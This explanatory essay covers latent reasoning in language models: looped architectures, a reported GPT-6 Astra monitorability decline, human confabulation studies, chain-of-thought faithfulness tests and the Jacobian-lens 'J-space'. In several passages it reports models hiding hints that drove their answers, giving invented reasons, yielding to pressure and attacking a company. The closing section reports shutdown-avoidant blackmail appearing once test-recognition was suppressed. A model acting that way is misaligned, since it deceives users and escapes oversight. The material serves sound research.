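Developers could also raise the limit. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* imagines a developer arguing for this on the grounds that human-readable text is surely not the most efficient way to express a thought. A token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. The vector from which the model picks it contains thousands of numbers, and nearly all of that detail is lost when the model picks a token.

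Coconut, a design that Hao and colleagues at Meta described in 2024, keeps the vector. It works like this:

1. The model takes in the question as usual, and the vectors pass through all its layers.
2. An ordinary model would now turn the final vector into probabilities and pick a token. Coconut skips this and feeds the final vector straight back in as the next input.
3. That vector passes through all the layers and produces another, which goes back in the same way. This continues for some number of passes.
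4. The model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer.

The model gets as many extra passes as a chain of thought would give it, and each pass sends far more information to the next than a word could. The total depth is the depth of a single pass multiplied by the number of passes, as in the last row of the table of depths.

That calculation assumes that nobody can read the vectors in between, and its result changes greatly if somebody can. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that produces text by refining a whole draft over many passes. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if its intermediate states are unreadable and 1.1 times if they are readable. Researchers have made some progress in decoding such states.

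There is less evidence that passing vectors along makes a model much better in practice. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes an August 2026 experiment with the "full-bandwidth transformer", which still writes tokens but passes the previous final vector along with each one. A small version wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems and was at least as accurate. Its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

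Recurrent depth, also called looping, has spread further. Raschka explains a 2025 version with eight layers. The vectors go through two opening layers, loop repeatedly through four middle layers, and then go through two closing layers. On each trip, the middle layers receive the result of the previous trip and the original output of the opening layers, so the question remains available to them. The researchers varied the number of trips at random during training, and anyone running the model can choose how many it makes. With 64 trips, a vector passes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers, though the computer stores the weights of only eight. The model can also stop early if another trip barely changes its prediction.

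Looping saves memory but not computation, since running 260 layers takes about the same amount of calculation whether or not the weights repeat. Looping helps with some tasks more than others. In the eight-layer model, scores on a test of common-sense sentence completion levelled off after about eight trips, while scores in mathematics and programming kept improving. A separate study from June 2025, which Raschka also summarises, found that looping barely changed the number of facts a model could store but made it better at multi-step mathematics. That fits the idea that extra depth adds steps rather than knowledge. In another experiment, looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18% less computing power in training to do as well as ordinary models of matching size that took the same computing power to run.

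A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and often does. Its depth may not be unusual, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. The worry is that developers can easily make the model run its layers more times.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source. According to Hashim, Greenblatt responded that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

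Their alarm came from how companies use written reasoning. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Several of the experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning out of sight.

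Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, Astra included, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used looping. If the figure is right, Astra does not run through anything like a thousand unreadable passes, and it must still write down any long piece of reasoning. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At their ordinary rate of growth, open models would take years even to double in depth. Raschka thinks Astra probably does use looping, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with a larger number of ordinary layers. OpenAI has not confirmed the design.

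In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI did confirm that Astra has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader of its chain of thought is less able to tell what it is doing. The overview also says that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it keeps more closely to what its developers intend. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed safety document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

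Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether looping caused this. Raschka doubts it and thinks Astra's reasoning is less informative mainly because there is less of it. More capable models tend to write less because they make fewer false starts, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to do about equally well. But the document quoted by The Stack reports lower monitorability across most output lengths, which suggests that short reasoning is only part of the explanation. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but greater depth may have contributed significantly.

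Pachocki had said in his reply that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and he explained them three days after the release in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise, and that models are getting better at controlling how they reason. He adds that better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all."

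He gives no figures for this, and he has an interest in directing attention away from Astra's design. But measurements by Greenblatt, one of Astra's sharpest critics, support the claim, and they predate Astra. Claude and Gemini models were already solving more problems without written steps in 2025, so a ban on looping would not have stopped the trend, though it would have kept the existing limit on depth.

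Looping has spread, as those who feared a precedent predicted, but Astra was not the first model to use it. The small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, sends every token through its 22 layers twice. On 20 November the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for each token. According to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the loops let the model reach the right answer in fewer tokens. The company has published the weights, so outsiders can count the loops and test what the model works out before it writes anything, which they cannot do with Astra.

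## When a person or an AI system explains a fast answer, is the explanation accurate?

When asked how they reached an answer, people and language models nearly always give an explanation. The explanation may be right because the reasoner has some record of what happened, or because they guessed well. A listener can't easily tell which, and psychologists have spent half a century devising experiments to distinguish the two.

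### Why people say they chose what they chose

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study they ran in a shop, disguised as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

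In another of their studies, the researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. On average, learning a pair doubled the share of students who gave the word it hinted at ("Tide" in this example), from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

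Some of these reasons were probably true. If 10% of students say "Tide" without the hint and 20% say it with the hint, about half of those who said it after the hint would have said it anyway. The experiment shows that the group overlooked a strong influence, but not which students were wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them, but these reports were also inaccurate. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for at least one word more than twice as many people reported an influence as the hint had probably affected.

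Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a response, they mostly ask themselves what would normally cause it, rather than consult a memory of their own thinking. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that their worst enemies weren't there.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea. Women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor and rated her in four ways. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments. The table shows correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

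| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate. The readers were very inaccurate about the other ratings, and their mistakes matched the outsiders' guesses. Each correlation was based on group averages for only five details, so the study could not have shown whether an individual reader knew something unusual about her own tastes. It still led Nisbett and Wilson to a useful standard, which applies equally well to machines. A correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the general situation.

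### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stockings and detergent studies could not show that any particular person was mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome*. They showed people two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead (In-Mind, *It's your choice!*).

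UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that the 120 students in the experiment spotted only 13% of the swaps at once. They voiced suspicions about roughly another 10% later, after explaining why they preferred a face they had turned down. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) puts the highest estimate of detection at 26% and extends the finding to the taste of jam and the smell of tea. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which people cited constantly but had stopped building on.

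Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons a confabulation. The British Psychological Society reports that in choice blindness experiments, people's explanations of choices they really made did not differ in emotion, detail or confidence from their explanations after a swap. A listener therefore can't use any of these to pick out the true explanations. If people remembered their reasons in the ordinary trials and invented them only after a swap, the two sets of explanations ought to sound different. Their similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, that people also confabulate about their real choices.

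The effect is at least as strong when people judge text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers. Developers often pay people to make such judgments, which they use to train language models. The participants then had to justify their choice while looking at the answer they had picked, but in 200 trials they were shown the rejected answer instead. They noticed 9% of the swaps. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

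However, some people who did not object gave reasons that fitted their original answer rather than the one on the screen. They seem to have kept some memory of their reasons without noticing that these did not match the answer shown.

### Thinking aloud instead of explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson relied on studies that asked people the wrong questions at the wrong time. Their theory is that people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. If people think aloud while they work, they only have to say it. If someone asks them afterwards why they did something, they have to search long-term memory or work out an answer, and working one out is often easier.

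Sometimes people can't answer a question about their own behavior from memory because the answer was never there. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, the researcher told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. People who have never compared themselves with the average can't remember why they differ from it, so they can only speculate.

Ericsson and Simon's best evidence comes from simpler tasks. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, before placing each card, people stated the rule they were following. They placed the card where the rule required on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In principle, though, someone could pick a pile first and then state a rule to suit it.

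The two sides also disagree about a 1931 experiment. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked about the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning.

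Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step mentioned the hint. The rest said the solution had come to them all at once, so they may have had no intermediate step to remember. But Maier had first shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the later one, the moving cord, had not. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for such mistakes, since people who lack a memory may fill the gap by inference, but it gives a listener no way to tell whether an explanation was remembered or inferred.

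The two sides agree more about fast answers than their dispute suggests. Ericsson and Simon accept that recognition, recall and well-practised skills often leave only the result in short-term memory, and that an expert may be unable to report steps that a novice can report. If Carlsen thought aloud during a game, the recording would probably capture much of his half-hour of checking but very little of the ten seconds in which he found the move. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of thinking aloud "is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

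Later work has weakened both positions somewhat. Ericsson and Simon also defended reports that people give immediately after a task, but later tests found that people forgot and made up a good deal in those reports. Asking people for reasons while they work can change how they work. In one study that Ericsson and Simon cite, clinical psychologists took two or three times as long to make judgments when they had to explain them.

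*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), however, argues that people who use the stocking study to discredit introspection are wrong about what introspection should reveal. The argument has some merit. A shopper may correctly report that the last pair felt softest. The order in which she handled the pairs may have caused that feeling, but she could not have observed this influence. Her report is then wrong only if she offers it as the whole explanation for her choice. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know their own sensations, plans and focus of attention better than anyone else does.

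### How Claude says it adds 36 and 59

Language models learn to explain reasoning from text that people wrote, so they might be expected to fall back on common knowledge in the same way. The clearest example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues traced the real method through the model's layers:

1. One path works with approximate sizes. It adds something near 36 to something near 60 and puts the total in the low nineties.
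2. A second path deals only with the last digits. It has learned, like an entry in a multiplication table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. Later layers combine the two results.

If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because that is the only number in the range that ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the estimate can be off by a few without making the answer wrong. Neither path carries a one from the units column to the tens.

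The model's claim to have carried the one shows no self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because anyone who had been to school would have guessed the same, even without knowing anything about language models. The model was probably not lying, since it had no apparent reason to hide its method.

This example is one sum in one small model, and the explanation came after the answer. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those words could have helped produce the 95, which would have made its account of carrying at least partly true. A chain of thought might therefore be a better guide than a later explanation, for much the same reason that thinking aloud is.

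### Hints that models use and don't mention

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer. They test this by introducing something that influences the answer and looking for it in the chain of thought. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or hidden data containing the answer. They checked that the model had used the hint, and then whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

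Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average considerably longer than those that included it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

The researchers then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers when a hint pointed to them. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Given a question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint pointing to fish, a model wrote a long argument for fish. Anthropic also trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, hoping that relying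 more on its written reasoning would make that reasoning more faithful. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The figures for other models are often much higher. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The lowest rate was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was not noticeably higher for larger models.

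DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young thinks the main reasons are that his hints were more explicit, that the company may have updated the model, and that his grader accepted looser acknowledgments. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% under one grading method and 98.9% under another, for the same text. A figure such as 25% is therefore the result of one particular test, not a fixed property of the model. Even so, both studies found that every model they tested sometimes left out a hint that had changed its answer.

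Most users never read a model's chain of thought, only the answer that follows it, and the answer is far more likely to omit that the model used a hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young counted 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

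| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the final answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the final answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The most extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 final answers. Young suggests that this is a by-product of training, not a plan to deceive. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave anything that looks suspicious out of that answer, while it stays in the reasoning, where it is useful.

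The word counts probably exaggerate the gap. Young's list includes ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. A model can also mention a professor's opinion without revealing that it is about to adopt that opinion. Nobody asked the models to list their influences. An answer that gives a letter and some supporting science is incomplete, and it also misleads the user if the science had nothing to do with the choice.

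Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models to explain answers that the researchers had manipulated. They requested lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and planted a sentence at the start of the model's own reasoning. One version gave the model's hatred of humans as the reason to leave out Einstein. A milder version gave the reason that pseudoscientists had exploited his name. Without a planted sentence, three models included the expected item, such as Einstein, more than 99% of the time. With one, the two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time and DeepSeek R1 between 26% and 44%.

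The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. Depending on the model, they gave the real reason 1% to 18% of the time after the hateful sentence, and 14% to 71% of the time after the milder one. Otherwise they tended to give a respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. This result would mean less if the models could no longer see their earlier reasoning when they answered, as happens in many chat systems. In at least one case the model evidently could, because it described the planted sentence in its "private" section and apologised for it.

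### When the written reasoning does real work

The main reply to the hint experiments is that they test written reasoning on tasks where the model hardly needs it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) makes this case. A model may write reasoning that doesn't affect its answer, but it may also use the text as working memory, to hold results it can't carry through its layers in any other way. When it does, the text has to contain the steps in some form, or the model would fail at the task.

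In the earlier results on arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about twice as many of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could reason in writing. It therefore probably needed the writing for roughly half of the problems it solved that way. It could have solved most of the others without writing, so what it wrote for those may have played no part in reaching the answer.

Researchers can also test for this by interfering with the text. Young reports that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them, and that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. Young also describes 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who found signs in models' activations that the models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing. Hao's planted sentences show that models act on what their reasoning contains, but not that they depend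 on the reasoning they write unprompted, since "No Einstein" works as an instruction wherever it comes from.

A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice test without writing out any reasoning. If the prompt contains "the answer is C", the model can copy the letter, even if an advanced chemistry question would otherwise take a page of working. This may explain why Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. That result at first seems to contradict Korbak and colleagues, because written reasoning should matter more on hard questions. If the hint were in a code that took a dozen steps to decipher, the model would probably have to write out the deciphering. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to make the chain of thought necessary.

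*Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, reported a broader set of tests. They measured how well a second AI system could work out what a model was doing, such as whether it was cheating on a task, by reading its chain of thought. The second system did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final answers. It also generally did better when the chain was longer, as one would expect if longer reasoning contains more of the steps the model needs. Monitorability is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can reveal cheating without being a complete or accurate account of the model's reasoning. It is also not guaranteed to last, since OpenAI has reported lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

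The hint experiments show that a model may not mention the professor in its chain of thought even when the professor's opinion decided its answer. A company that checks for improper influences by searching the reasoning for them will therefore miss some. The experiments don't show that the steps in a long calculation are fictitious. If a model writes out forty lines of algebra and goes wrong when someone alters line twelve, it was using line twelve. Duncker's remark about people thinking aloud applies here too, but a model's written steps may also play no part in producing its answer, so researchers have to check that the answer depends on a step before they rely on that step as an explanation.

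Even then, the explanation will leave out what happened inside each forward pass. When a model answers at once, there is no written working to check, and its later explanation deserves about as much trust as the story about carrying the one.

### Where people and models differ

Both people and models explain fast answers largely by drawing on general knowledge about how such answers come about. This knowledge describes people more accurately than it describes models. Nisbett and Bellows's readers said that a good academic record had raised their opinion of the applicant's intelligence. They were applying a common belief about people, which was true of them. Claude applied a common belief about how people add and was wrong, because it adds differently. A model's explanations may therefore be least reliable where its methods differ most from ours, and readers will not be able to tell this from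 how fluent the explanations are.

Unlike a person, a model can also reread an exact record of everything it has written in the conversation. Wu gave fifteen models a version of the choice-blindness test. After a model chose one of two answers and explained why, Wu thanked it for preferring the other one and asked for its reasons. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. By comparison, people missed 91% of the swaps.

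But the models were mostly checking a transcript of their earlier replies. When the first reply gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Three other models also got significantly worse, though six remained almost perfect. People have no transcript to check, but the participants whose reasons still fitted their original choice had kept something they never put into words.

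A model may have no earlier choice to remember. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. A person who agrees to do this normally has an option in mind, but the models did not. The text before the researchers asked for the choice was identical in every run, so the model was in exactly the same state each time, yet the answers were spread across all ten options. The models could remember a secret choice if they had one. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the text and marked it as secret, the models later gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

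After a model named an option, it explained why it preferred that option, whichever one it had named. The explanation could not describe an earlier decision, because the model had not made one. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so a model may answer "seven" rather than "four" only by chance.

Models are also much more likely than most people to say what the listener seems to want. When Wu correctly named the choice a model had made but pressed it to change its mind, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. An explanation from such a system may reflect the wording of the question more than anything the model did beforehand. Hao and colleagues found activations associated with flattery in a small Qwen model while it gave invented reasons for leaving people and things off its lists. The link was moderate and they looked at only one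 model, so this is a clue at most. But it suggests that "confabulation", which implies sincerity, may be too generous a word in some cases and may not apply in others.

Explanations are easier to check in models than in people because researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point. They can ask it the same question with and without a hint, or change one line of its reasoning, and see how that particular answer is affected. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of people, so they couldn't tell which of the students who said "Tide" did so because their mothers used it. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, including the J-space, and compare what they find with the model's self-reports.

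## Can unstated steps be read from inside a language model?

Anyone who runs a language model can record all of its activations, but these are numbers without labels. To learn what the model is working out, researchers need a way to turn them into something people can understand.

The simplest way to read a model's unstated steps is the logit lens. A researcher takes a vector from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the step that normally turns the final vector into word probabilities. This works quite well in the last layers. In earlier layers it often produces nonsense, because the layers don't all encode information the same way. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI website Hugging Face, shows the problem in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. Given the unfinished sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens produced "spider" only after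 layer 26. With a newer method, the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word for the next three layers.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, whether or not it is about to say it. The method has four steps:

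1. Take the vector at one layer and one position in a text. Calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change the final vector, both at that position and at every later one. The resulting grid of numbers is called a Jacobian.
2. Do the same at other positions and in a thousand different texts, and average the grids.
3. To read a new vector from that layer, multiply it by the average grid. This gives a rough estimate of the final vector it tends to lead to.
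4. Turn that estimate into word probabilities in the usual way, and look at the words at the top of the list.

In symbols, the first two steps are

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

and the last two are

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The fraction is the rate at which the final vector at position $t'$ changes with $h_{\ell,t}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and texts. The second formula is the model's formula for predicting its next token, with $J_\ell h_\ell$ in place of the final vector. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens.

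The averaging matters most, because it removes effects specific to one question and keeps the general one. In a question about legs, the pattern for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8", but across many texts, its average effect is to make the model more likely to say "spider".

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own pattern. The J-space is everything the model can represent by adding a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer, so most of what changes in the activations from one moment to the next doesn't correspond to a word. *J-Space* notes that this figure doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the network or holds a tenth of the information.

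### Changing a hidden step

Finding "spider" in a list of words doesn't prove that the model used it. To test whether it did, the researchers measured the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns, swapped them, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. This changed Claude's answer about the number of legs on the web-spinning animal from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the answer that fitted the new middle step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

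The researchers found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers directly, as expected if the model works out the animal first and the number afterwards. If the "spider" pattern instead contained a trace of "8", so that swapping the animal also swapped the answer, both swaps should work at the same layers.

The researchers also tested whether Claude uses the same pattern to answer different kinds of question. They asked it four questions about France, each time replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". According to Anthropic, Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap could have changed only one of the answers. Swaps were less reliable in a larger test that also covered months,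 animals and number words. They worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, either because Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens doesn't capture them well.

The strongest evidence that the J-space matters comes from swapping parts of Claude's pattern for a hidden step, such as "China". The researchers estimated the pattern without using the lens, then separated the part in the J-space, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the pattern's variation, from the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest changed it in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

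Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. His results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited. He considers the core claims replicated, though several effects were weaker. Swapping the middle step changed Qwen's answers to two-step questions, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, so this test doesn't show that Qwen goes through the middle step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are closely linked in the model. He could not reproduce the results on arithmetic or planning rhymes, perhaps because of mistakes in his setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

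Nanda is still convinced that models have this kind of working memory, and the splitting experiment is hard to explain without it. But the best evidence that models use this memory to link several steps comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

### What goes on without words

The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish that didn't name the language, gave it various tasks, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

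| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes, after someone inserts a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

In all five tasks, Claude uses the fact that the passage is in Spanish, but it takes that fact from the J-space only when it has to name the language or reason about it. It can write Spanish, which it has practised on an enormous amount of text, without using the J-space.

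Some practised skills use information that doesn't enter the J-space unless someone asks for it. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line in about the right place, so it must be tracking the length. Yet the researchers found no numbers with the lens while Claude did this. When they asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Replacing the forties with sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "65", but the same change had no effect on where Claude broke the lines.

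The researchers also tried removing the J-space by deleting the ten strongest word patterns at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive, find facts in a passage and recognise ungrammatical sentences about as well as before, but its score on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. It also became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then write down intermediate results instead of holding them in the J-space.

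Some of a model's silent reasoning is already in a form close to words, but well-practised skills mostly aren't. Similarly, a chess master can often describe the calculation behind a move, but less often the recognition that suggested it. Yet translation, which seems like a practised skill for a language model, suffered badly without the J-space. The researchers say they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and they suggest defining a model's automatic processing as whatever works without it.

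### The likeness to human conscious access

The experiments drew on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes run separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it and the person can talk about it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research". They helped develop the modern version of the theory, so they have an interest in its success, but they also proposed tests that it might have failed.

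In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers looked for something like the brain's "ignition" in Claude. When people are shown a barely visible image, their brain activity tends to jump to one of two states, seen or not seen, with little in between. The researchers gave Claude a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled on one country or the other.

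The researchers also tested self-control. Claude read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name a different country. When the researchers deleted "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, Claude wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. The deletion barely affected its ability to name France when asked to. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the front of the human brain holds back an automatic response.

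They also list differences between the brain and the model. The brain keeps a thought going by passing signals in loops, while a standard language model runs each pass in one direction only. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Everything earlier in the text remains equally available to it, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. Anthropic adds that people's conscious thoughts include images, sounds and planned movements, but the J-space consists almost entirely of words. The knight that flashed into Anand's mind would therefore have no obvious place in it.

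Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness are more doubtful about the comparison. In their commentary, part of the set by Dehaene and colleagues, they point out that a workspace is supposed to connect separate specialised systems, and nobody has shown that language models have such systems. They and Anthropic also distinguish being able to report and use a thought from having an experience, and the swaps are evidence only of the first.

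The first is the one that matters for explaining answers, and it is limited in both cases. Dehaene and Naccache expect models, like people, to invent reasons for processing they cannot access. They cite Claude's false account of how it adds numbers as a likely example.

### When a model recognises a test

The lens can detect thoughts that a model has good reason to hide or simply doesn't mention. In the test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown, the researchers ran six versions of the story 30 times each. Claude never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers switched off the patterns for 28 words and word fragments connected with staged situations, Claude mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

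In the other 93%, Claude still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. So its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test, though some of it apparently did.

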